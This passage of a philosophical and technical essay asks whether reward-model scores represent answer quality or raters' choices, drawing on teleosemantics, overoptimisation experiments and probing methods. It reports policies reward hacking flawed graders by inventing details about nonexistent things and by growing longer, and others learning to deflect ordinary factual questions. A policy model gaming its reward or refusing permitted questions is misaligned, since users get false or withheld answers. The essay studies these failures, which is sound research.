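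Parts of a real reward model can resemble a hypothetical one built by chance. An activation might correlate with correctness by accident, while no later part of the network uses it to compute the score. Its gradient is then zero, so training does not act on it. A probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could still detect the correlation. On a historical theory, preference training gave this activation no function, even if it correlates with correctness as strongly as an activation the reward head relies on.

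### Raters' choices or quality?

If we grant that training is a form of selection, there is a simple four-premise argument that it selects a reward model for predicting raters' choices, not for tracking quality.

1. Preference training keeps or strengthens a state because the state lowers the loss.
2. The loss depends only on the texts and on the raters' choices.
3. In some pairs the raters' choices depart from quality, and the texts contain clues to where this happens.
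4. What a state represents depends on what training kept it for tracking.

If all of these hold, the score has the function of predicting raters' choices, and it performs that function even when it agrees with a mistaken rater.

Under gradient descent, states persist by lowering the loss, which depends only on the texts and the raters' choices. For example, an answer in the training data might recommend a drug that works, and the raters might like the answer. If the drug didn't work but nobody had found out, the texts and choices would be the same, so training would produce exactly the same network. If the raters had chosen differently, the network would have been different, whether or not the drug worked.

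A frog also has contact with a fly only through light, but its survival depended on the fly itself. If the dark specks in the pond had not been food, frogs would have starved however well they detected them. A reward model's training depends instead on the labels, so a network that perfectly predicts every label, including the mistaken ones, gets a perfect loss.

As for departures from quality, the raters in the invented example chose the wrong answer in 90 of the 1,000 pairs, and were likelier to do so when it was the longer one, so length is a clue to when they go wrong. The table gives the average loss of three graders, each with its best-fitting weights, and what the same graders would have scored if every label had named the correct answer. (A grader that always predicts an even split has a loss of 0.693.)

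| Grader | Average loss on the raters' choices | Average loss if the labels were always right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02·correct + 0.92·long | 0.271 | 0.099 |
| 2.31·correct | 0.303 | 0.094 |
| 1.45·long | 0.486 | 0.501 |

The grader that copies the raters' bias has a lower loss on their choices than the grader that ignores length, but a higher loss against the truth. Gradient descent reduces the loss on the raters' choices, so it will move from the unbiased grader to the biased one, even though accuracy doesn't distinguish them. If the raters had made their 90 mistakes equally often in both groups, the best length weight would have been zero, so the 0.92 is due entirely to their bias.

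A more capable network could do worse. Suppose the wrong answer had a confident tone in exactly the 90 pairs where the raters erred. A grader that combined tone with correctness could then bring its loss close to zero by scoring those 90 wrong answers above the right ones.

The premise about representation is easier to dispute, because selection favours whole chains of effects, as it did with the antelopes' haemoglobin. In most pairs the rater chose an answer because it was correct, so a state that responded to correctness lowered the loss. The choice can still be singled out over correctness because raters sometimes reject correct answers, and in those cases the loss depends on the choice.

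That answer works for the score as a whole but less well for its parts. Removing the correctness term and refitting raises the loss from 0.271 to 0.486, while doing the same with the length term raises it only to 0.303, about a seventh as large an increase. If raters chose correct answers because they checked them, then the correctness term lowers the loss because it tracks correctness, and any good explanation of why training kept that term has to include this. A reward model could thus have a part that represents correctness inside a score whose function is to predict approval, much as a political forecaster might keep accurate unemployment figures to predict votes.

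Cappelen and Dever's main example has the same structure. SmartCredit, an imaginary network, reads a person's financial and social media records and returns a credit score. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. A woman called Lucie gets 550 and wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank tells her how the network works and how its designers trained it. But that explanation would be just as true if the number were a prediction of the score a human assessor would have given her. If the assessors marked down people from certain districts for no good reason, the training would have rewarded SmartCredit for doing the same.

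Cappelen and Dever use a system's causal history to explain how its output can be about risk. They are optimistic because theories on which meaning depends on things outside the speaker have long allowed a word to refer to something its users often misidentify. For a reward model, the difficulty is to say whether its causal history makes its output refer to the property that developers asked raters to judge or to the judgments the raters gave.

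### Does human feedback reach the world?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the selection requirement to language models in general. It concludes that the activations of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these activations towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's annotations of the model's outputs. The paper argues that a system can still have abilities that matter for dealing with the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world.

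Beliefs and choices can differ, though. A rater who prefers a long wrong answer may believe it is correct, or may see the mistake and still like the answer for its friendly explanation. The training loss is the same in both cases. "Human beliefs" is therefore a good description of what a reward model tracks only when raters choose based on what they believe, as a conscientious rater would when asked which of two sums is right.

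Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, had argued for the opposite conclusion. They ask whether the internal states of a language model that handles only text can be about things in the world. They answer that this requires a causal chain that carries information from the world to the state, and a history that gives the state the function of carrying that information.

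The chain can be long. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others say, but their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, language models add one more link to a chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the relevant history in RLHF. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and ask workers to rank the model's outputs by explicit norms such as truthfulness. Whether an output meets that norm depends on the facts. They argue that the language model therefore acquires the "ultimate function" of producing true statements, in addition to its immediate function of predicting tokens, and so misrepresents when it states a falsehood.

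Coelho Mollo and Millière repeated the argument in a blog post when the paper was published in its final form in 2026. They say that where training selects internal states for producing more accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. In RLHF, whether training selects for accuracy depends on the reward model. They describe the reward model's task as predicting how people would rank an output. If raters would rank a false answer highly, the language model gets a high reward for it, and no later step in the process revokes that reward.

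They have a possible reply in a footnote, where they say that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a system has such a function. They note that prey animals often misrepresent the presence of a predator, as vervets do with their eagle calls. But false eagle calls do nothing to sustain the signal, and the vervets merely tolerate them. In the invented example, the length term is in the grader because it matches the raters' mistakes. Training rewards this error instead of merely tolerating it, so the error counts against the idea that the score's function was accuracy.

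*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2023) argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which go hungry when their detectors misfire. In the paper's account, training instead selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and they borrow their connection to the world from human raters. Cojocariu concludes that only organisms with experience achieve grounding and that no test conducted in language could reveal it. One can accept the point about borrowing without accepting that conclusion. A borrowed connection can also be good, for example when raters run code before choosing, so that their choices reflect facts about the code rather than an impression from skimming it.

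*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply texts and ratings, and since people can alter these freely, nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection by itself, because an experimenter can also alter a frog's pond, and that doesn't show that the frog fails to represent its surroundings. But the argument does show that a reward model's content depends on its labels. If every label were reversed, the same algorithm would build a grader that scores wrong answers highest.

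Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 post, worried that the selection requirement is too easy to meet. Engineers tune an oven's temperature controller until its internal states guide it well, so those states would seem to represent something too. Perhaps they do represent the temperature, but it isn't a serious problem for the theory if such a simple device represents something simple. For a reward model, the more pressing problem is which content it has, and the theory gives an answer that most developers would not want.

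An LLM judge's verdicts may also be about quality because they are written in a human language. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects the claim that language models have contentful mental states, but argues that their outputs are meaningful because they belong to an existing language. If so, "Answer A is correct" is about correctness when a judge writes it, whatever training selected the judge's activations for, just as it is when a badly informed person writes it. A bare reward of 2.02 isn't a sentence in any language, so it can't get its meaning this way.

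### What the base model brings

Most of a reward model's training is spent learning to predict text, as a base model. Preference training then puts some of the base model's states to a new use. Biology has many similar cases, such as feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly and now have both functions.

Researchers also dispute what those earlier states track. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that tracking truth is useful for so many tasks that we should take seriously the hypothesis that language models do it. The clearest case in favour is Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The board position determines which moves are legal, so tracking the board is an excellent way to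 predict the next move. Truth constrains ordinary text less strictly. A model that predicts what people write about medicine benefits from tracking what is true, but also what people commonly get wrong. Pretraining could therefore favour one state for "true" and another for "what a confident writer would say", and leave both available to the reward head.

Whether the head's score depends more on correctness or on shown working may have little to do with the preference data. Suppose, in the version of the example where every correct answer shows its working and no wrong answer does, that the base model has one activation for correct answers and another, ten times as large, for worked derivations. A developer trains only the head, with its weights starting at zero. At each step the gradient on the second weight is ten times that on the first, so the second weight becomes ten times as large.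 It also multiplies an activation ten times as large, so derivations end up with 100 times the influence on the score. A correct answer gains 2.02, of which 2.00 comes from the derivation and 0.02 from the correctness. If the two activations had been the same size, each would have supplied 1.01, and the loss would still have been 0.271.

So the raters' choices explain the total of 2.02, and pretraining explains how it divides. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma kept different values after training on identical preferences, and something similar may explain this. Where the preference data favoured neither pattern, preference training cannot have selected either. In that case, a Llama-based model that scores words for achievement highly has kept a leaning from earlier training. It is not misrepresenting what its raters wanted, because preference training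 gave it no standard to meet on that point.

### When raters disagree

So far, "quality" has meant correctness, which a rater can be wrong about. Two raters who disagree about the answer to a sum can't both be right, but two who disagree about which reply is more helpful may be, because they know different things or want different amounts of detail. When helpfulness depends on the person, approval and quality are harder to separate. If a well-informed user would still be glad of a reply a week later, it is helpful in nearly every sense that matters. But the rater may not judge the reply as that user would, because the rater is often someone else, who reads quickly and doesn't have the user's problem to solve.

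The loss does not distinguish error from difference of taste. In the conflict pairs of the example, raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time. This could be because every rater errs one time in four, or because a quarter of the raters always choose the longer answer and the rest never do. In both cases, two raters picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and the fitted weights would be identical. Asking the same raters again would tell the cases apart, because the second group would repeat its choices and the first would not, but the standard loss does not take into account who made each choice. No grader could do better than the fitted one on these pairs, because at most 75% of the choices can be predicted from the texts alone. Disagreement among raters may partly explain why the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues failed to predict about a third of held-out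 choices.

When raters' tastes differ, there may be no single property for the score to represent. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare three replies about a leaking tap: a quick tip, a full guide, and the advice to call a plumber. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the guide, then the plumber, then the tip. The third prefers the plumber, then the tip, then the guide. Two thirds of raters then prefer the tip to the guide, two thirds prefer the guide to the plumber, and two thirds prefer the plumber to the tip. No three scores can reproduce this cycle of preferences. If each comparison appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula achieves its lowest loss, 0.693, by giving all three replies the same score. A predictor that could assign each pair its own probability would reach 0.637. The equal scores suggest that raters find the replies equally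 good, although every rater has a favourite.

Checkable tasks avoid most of this problem. When a developer takes labels from an answer key or from running the code, the labels don't depend on whether anyone likes long answers, so the argument that training selects for approval no longer applies. Training instead selects the reward model to track whether an answer passes the check, which is close to correctness if the check is thorough but falls short of it if the tests miss certain bugs.

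### Which contents survive

When a reward model is trained on people's choices, its training history rules out several accounts of what the score was selected to track. Training did not select it to track length alone, because a grader that used only length would have had a much higher loss. Nor did training select it to track correctness alone, because it moved the score away from correctness wherever raters favoured longer answers. Training also cannot have selected the score to track a property that had no influence on the raters, such as whether medical advice would have helped the patient a year later, even if the score turns out to correlate with that property. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, similarly warns that a structural match between a network and one thing may be a by-product of another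 match that better explains what the network does.

What training selects the parts inside the score to track depends on why the raters chose as they did, which the data set does not record. One example is the grader that cannot tell correct answers from worked derivations. If the raters looked only for a derivation and would have chosen it even when the result was wrong, correctness played no part in lowering the loss, so the training history rules it out as the content. If they checked the results, correctness remains a candidate, alongside the derivation and the raters' preference. Neander's definition favours the derivation, because that is what the network could respond to. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what has to be true for the signal's consumer to succeed. During preference training the only consumer is the loss calculation, which gives a low loss when the rater chose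 the answer with the higher score, so the content would be that raters prefer this answer. Correctness would be the reason they prefer it. More pairs of the same kind would not decide between the three candidates.

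## Who uses the score, and does that use give it a meaning?

During preference training, only the loss calculation uses the score. After that, developers pass the reward model's scores to an algorithm that trains a policy, and use them in several other ways. On theories like Millikan's, where a signal's content depends on what its consumer needs, these later uses could give the score a content that preference training did not.

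### What each consumer does with the score

The best-known user of the score is the algorithm that updates the policy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with the average of the other seven, then makes answers that score above this average more likely and the rest less likely. It repeats this with new prompts for 600 steps, with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Preference training determines scores only up to an added constant for each prompt, but the constant doesn't affect the updates because the algorithm compares only answers to the same prompt.

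Best-of-n selection draws n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. A developer can also use the scores to filter training data for another model, keeping only the answers above a threshold. If the same threshold applies to every prompt, the result depends on the constant added to each prompt's scores, which preference training does not determine. The filter could then discard every answer to one prompt and keep poor answers to another.

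Developers also compare two policies by their average scores on the same prompts, where the constants cancel out. They compare reward models by training a policy with each and looking at the results. The reward model's head is a consumer of the activations, which it turns into the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan does not seem to require consumers to be cognitive systems, so a weighted sum or an update algorithm can qualify.

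Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards such as "7" as syntax, like the words of a sentence, and say that their meaning is a preference over policies. Two sets of rewards that rank all policies alike therefore mean the same thing, even if the numbers differ. This is a sensible account of what the numbers do, but under it a reward cannot be wrong about quality. The fitted grader from the running example, with weights of 2.02 for correctness and 0.92 for length, would express a preference for correct answers and, less strongly, for long ones. That may not be the preference its developers had in mind, but the standard it then fails to meet comes from the developers, not from what the rewards mean.

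### The argument from consumers

Applied to a finished reward model, Millikan's theory gives the following argument.

1. A signal's content is the condition that explains how its consumer succeeded in the past.
2. The update algorithm succeeds when the policy's average score goes up.
3. It can succeed in this whatever the answers are like, as long as the policy can learn which ones score higher.
4. Developers succeed when the policy gives good answers, and they keep the reward models that helped them achieve this.
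5. Those reward models helped because, in the cases the developers checked, better answers got higher scores.

The first three premises imply that the update algorithm's use of the score does not make it represent quality. The first premise and the last two imply that the developers' use does, but only for the cases they checked.

The third premise is plausible because the algorithm would still work if the reward model were replaced with a program that counts commas. It would produce a policy that writes a great many commas, and by the algorithm's measure the training would have gone perfectly.

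The algorithm's own function is only to raise the score, just as the function of the frog's prey-catching system, on Papineau's account, is only to catch insects. Someone might object to the second premise that the algorithm's function is to improve answers, because engineers kept this kind of algorithm for the useful models it produced. But if the algorithm raises the score and the answers get worse, engineers should look for the fault in the reward model.

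The fifth premise requires that developers actually check. Wang and colleagues tried two common remedies for flawed scores, a penalty on length and a rule that takes the lower of two reward models' scores. On 300 prompts, LLM judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's 66.6% of the time with neither remedy, 60.4% with the length penalty and 61.4% with the two reward models. A developer who saw these results would drop both remedies. If another remedy had done better because its scores followed quality more closely, it would have the history that the premise describes. But such a check does not select for scores that follow quality on kinds of question missing from the 300 prompts.

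### Is the developers' intention enough?

A possibly simpler view is that the score means quality because developers built it to measure quality. Philosophers call this derived meaning because it comes from the thoughts of the people who make or use a thing. For example, a dashboard warning light means low oil because the manufacturer decided it would. On this view, the score has been about quality from the start, and a high score for a bad answer is a mistake.

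There is nothing wrong with derived meaning, and it is probably what developers have in mind when they say that a grader got an answer wrong. The trouble is how little it requires. A developer could decide that a coin toss stands for quality, and heads would then be a mistake whenever the answer was bad. The intention sets a standard for the score without telling us anything about how the network computes it or how it will score a new answer. (The "deployment functions" from the previous section require more, because a component must actually contribute to the system's purpose to have one.)

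Philosophers also avoid derived meaning because a theory of how minds come to have content would be circular if it started from people's intentions. That reason doesn't apply to reward models, because their content can depend on human minds as long as it depends on something that has worked.

### One score, several contents

If a score's content depends on who or what uses it, one score may have several contents. For the loss calculation, it means that raters prefer this answer, while for developers checking their policies, it means that this answer is better. Papineau thought that a state with many uses has the content that makes sense of all of them, and "raters prefer this answer" would make sense of both uses here if raters always chose the better answer. But when raters choose badly, the loss calculation succeeds if the score matches their choices, whereas the developers need it to differ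 from them.

Millikan's theory does exclude some consumers, because it requires that producer and consumer have adapted to each other. Suppose that foxes learn to find beavers by listening for tail splashes. The splash helps the foxes, but that isn't why beavers splash, so it is only a cue to the foxes and still means danger, not "beaver here". In the simplest form of RLHF, the update algorithm is in the fox's position. Developers finish the reward model first and then leave it unchanged, so the algorithm's success or failure has no effect on how the model scores.

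The reward model's head uses the activations, while something else uses the score. This is another reason why a state inside the model could represent correctness even if the score represents only what raters prefer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* concludes from Shea's theory that researchers have to study a model's mechanisms to find out what it represents, because they need to know which later parts use a state.

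### Why optimisation is an unusual consumer

Whenever the reward model overrates an answer, the update algorithm makes similar answers more common. This changes the conditions in which the score was reliable, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet doesn't add more pellets to its pond.

In the running example's preference pairs, one answer was always one unit longer than the other, and the fitted grader added 0.92 to the longer one's score. The pairs include no longer answers, so another grader could fit them equally well and level off. But if this grader adds 0.92 for every further unit, a short correct answer scores 2.02 and a wrong answer three units longer scores 2.77. Any wrong answer more than 2.19 units longer than the correct one would outscore it.

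Suppose a policy initially gives short correct answers 60% of the time, short wrong ones 39% of the time, and long wrong ones 1% of the time. To find the best policy by the grader's scores, with a penalty on drift from the starting policy, we multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(t·r) and rescale the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's score and t is the strength of optimisation. A weaker penalty gives a higher t. The last column of the table shows how often the grader ranks the correct answer first when we draw one correct and one wrong answer from the policy.

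| Strength t | Correct answers | Average score | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.24 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 89% | 1.89 | 71% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 2.33 | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% | 2.74 | under 0.1% |

The grader is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls because the policy gradually stops producing short wrong answers, which the grader ranks correctly, and leaves only the wrong answers that the grader overrates. Of the strengths in the table, the policy performs best at 2, although the grader misranks most pairs at that point. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

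*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three answers has a starting probability of 2% and the highest reward. The reward still correlates positively with acceptability at the start because the bad answer is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, stresses that a good fit to preference data does not show what will happen when the score becomes the target.

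### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the rater and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers that it had labelled. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score.

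They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

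In both formulas, α reflects the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher peaks.

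Gao and colleagues also considered whether random error could explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold gain would be a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, the expected gold gain would be half the proxy gain. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. They give the example of a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

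In this experiment the gold model was also the rater, so on heavily optimised answers the proxies failed even to predict the rater's choices, which training had selected them to do. Human raters' mistakes would add to this error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, and smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes overoptimisation as persisting across training methods and in selection among finished answers.

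In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy could achieve. It grew roughly as the square root of log M. If it were simply proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only 40%. (For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%.)

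Their mathematical model may explain why growth is so slow. It treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so the best estimate for an answer that appears in no comparison is the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the most a policy can be expected to find is the best of these. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which this model mostly leaves out. Still, it is consistent with the consumer argument's conclusion that past success supports the score only as far as the checks went.

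Wang and colleagues tested policies and reward models built on Qwen and Llama. Both reward models agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs. After reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score, measured in standard deviations, had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling. The researchers attribute this to the penalty on drift, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in most of their runs.

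Policies trained with the two reward models developed opposite habits, although the reward models were equally accurate. When asked about 300 studies, towns, novels and other things that don't exist, policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, while those trained with the Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30%. The second group had learned to deflect questions, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. Answer length was associated with 14% to 30% of the unmatched gain, although the researchers caution that this is only a correlation. The share was largest for policies whose answers had grown from 218 tokens to 847.

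Training left one bad habit, adopting a wrong answer that the question suggested, roughly unchanged. Both reward models scored answers that did this about as highly as answers that did not. An update algorithm amplifies errors that the reward model scores higher, but only leaves in place those that the reward model misses. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports active damage in models that handle more than text. In many settings, answers whose reward had risen during training failed more often than answers overall.

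Developers can limit the damage by replacing the reward model as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found diminishing gains from repeated rounds. Wang and colleagues also tried checking a random 20% of answers during training. For these, they used the gold score instead of the proxy's and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. The judges then preferred the trained policy's answers 71.4% of the time, up from 66.6%. Both methods weaken the third premise of the consumer argument, because the algorithm's success now depends partly on something besides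 one fixed reward model.

### Misrepresentation, or no representation?

A reward model that gives a high score to a confident description of a nonexistent novel may be misrepresenting the answer as good, or it may be responding correctly to specific detail without representing quality at all. A falling gold score is compatible with either explanation.

If developers kept the reward model because better answers scored higher in their checks, then on Millikan's theory the high score can be an error, like the frog's snap at a pellet. The score's content need not be limited to the kinds of answer they checked. Such a limit would make the score neither true nor false of an invented novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Millikan deals with a similar problem. The frog's state doesn't mean "food in the presence of oxygen and gravity", because content includes only conditions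 that normally vary with the state. The answers in the developers' checks were all of an ordinary kind, so that condition didn't vary either. The content can then be simply "better answer", which makes the score for the invented novel false. Success in the checked cases can explain why a score is about quality, even for other kinds of answer, but it gives little reason to trust the score there.

Without a history of checks, only the developers' intention makes the score a mistake. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiment may also have had no internal state that responded to factual correctness. Even before any optimisation, they gave the original policies' answers almost the same scores whether or not those answers adopted a wrong suggestion. If nothing else inside the models responded to that difference, Neander's definition rules out correctness as a content here, as it ruled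 out food for the frog. The test was narrow and used small models, so the models might still respond to other errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic.

The early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves is stronger evidence for representation than the later fall is against it. Up to the peak, the proxy scores helped to find answers that the gold model preferred, and a developer who stopped there would have succeeded because of those scores. Millikan derives content from this kind of success. But we still can't tell from this success whether the proxy tracked what made those answers better or something that usually went with it.

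### Reward as evidence of value

Perhaps a reward doesn't need to represent quality to be useful. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about natural minds, De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals are evidence about value and do not constitute it. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the reward and should also maximise it. If reward in animals is an innate signal, such as the taste of sugar, it is easy to see how they learn from it, but the best possible life would then consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's goals, such as their children's happiness, it is hard to explain how the person learned those goals.

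De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind estimates and pursues a quantity he calls basic value, and that a reward signal is evidence about that quantity, much as the light on your retina is evidence of how far away a chair is. You can discount misleading evidence once you know where it came from, as you do with an optical illusion. You can also revise an estimate by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut and reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although the taste hasn't changed.

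The proposal also has a formal version. In a common learning rule, the value V of a situation s changes by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the situation that follows. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, δ is positive and the sound becomes a sign of value. De Font-Reaulx treats r as a noisy observation of basic value. Under standard technical assumptions, the estimates still converge on the true values if r is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero at each step. If the signal is systematically misleading, they do not. His example is an agent whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

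A grader that favours length fails this condition. The fitted grader adds 0.92 for each unit of length whether or not the answer is better, and scoring more answers won't average out this bias. A developer who knows about the bias can treat the score as evidence of quality and discount the points a long answer gets for its length. The ordinary update algorithm can't do this, because it has no estimate of quality apart from the score.

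This would make a reward more like smoke, which is good evidence of fire without representing it. A score could then guide a developer well even if it were only a cue, provided the developer knew when to trust it. But De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, so a person could spend a life pursuing holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value accurate. Developers of a reward model have to supply that standard themselves, by specifying what quality means for the task and judging some answers without using the score.

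## How can the conditions for representation be tested in a network?

Anyone who has a grader's weights can read every activation inside it, change any of them, and watch what happens to the score. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that philosophers widely place on representation and turned them into tests for someone with this kind of access. Her setting has a network, a property such as correctness, and a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations at some point in the network represent the property if they meet three criteria:

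1. Information: the pattern of activations across the task's inputs bears information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a given input to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that theories like Neander's or Millikan's can adapt, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Probes test whether the activations carry information about a property, and interventions on the activations test whether the network uses that information. Testing for misrepresentation also requires an intervention, and conflict pairs are the best place to try it.

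### Probes

A linear probe for correctness computes

p = sigmoid(v·h + c)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is a list of weights, c is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The researcher runs the grader on answers labelled correct or wrong, saves h for each, and fits v and c to the labels while leaving the grader itself unchanged. The probe then has to classify answers it was not fitted to.

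A probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h. Mutual information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z minus what remains once h is known, and the expected loss can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. If half the answers are correct, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.6 bits of information about Z. A bad probe shows very little, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read.

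The probe needs to be simple because a large enough one could do the arithmetic itself. The text of a sum and its answer already determines whether the answer is correct, so later layers can't add any information about correctness beyond what the input tokens contain. A linear probe can only succeed if the network has already put that information into a form that its next layers could easily use. Harding treats linearity as a sensible default, which evidence about a particular network could overturn.

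Even a simple probe can mislead, because a linear probe trained on 1,000 answers with 4,096 activations each can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured on new answers. As a control, the researcher shuffles the labels and retrains the probe, which should lower its accuracy on new answers to 50%. If the accuracy stays higher, the probe may be recognising answers it has memorised, perhaps because reworded copies of the same answers appear in both the training and test sets with the same labels.

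Surface cues such as length need a separate control. In the running example of 1,000 preference pairs, the correct answer is the longer one in 800, so a probe that has learned only length will identify the correct answer 80% of the time. Knowing which answer is longer reduces the uncertainty about which is correct from 1 bit to 0.72. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what activations add to this kind of baseline. The researcher trains one probe on length alone and another on length and the activations. If the losses are 0.72 and 0.62 bits, the activations add 0.10 bits, however well a probe on the activations alone performs.

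This control covers only the cues the researcher thought of. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had evidently detected a feature that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

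### Interventions

Ablation removes something from the activations and lets the network finish its computation. To remove a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

At the last layer of a reward model, where the score is r = w·h + b, removing the component of the activation h along a unit vector v lowers the score by (v·h)(w·v). If w·v is zero, removing that component doesn't change the score, even if a probe can read a property perfectly along v.

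Harding sets two requirements for a clean ablation. Every plausible probe for the property should become less certain, and probes for other properties should give nearly the same results as before. The output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural leaves 50% on each, the model was using that information. If the model now puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", it still gets singular and plural right, and the ablation has damaged something else. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues compared the effect with that of an ablation of the same size in a random direction.

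If ablating a component has no effect, that doesn't prove the component had no role. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike coincide. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Similarly, if a grader assesses correctness in two places, researchers may have to remove both to see any change.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the grader on one answer, saves the activations of a component, and inserts them while the grader processes another answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention. One common way to express the effect is

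(patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

If the answer that supplies the activations scores 2.02, the answer that receives them scores 0, and patching the component raises the second score to 1.01, the patch has transferred half of the difference in score. An advantage of patching over ablation is that the component only takes values that some real input produces. But patching a component transfers every difference between the answers that affects its activations. If one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, a large effect could be due entirely to length.

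Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

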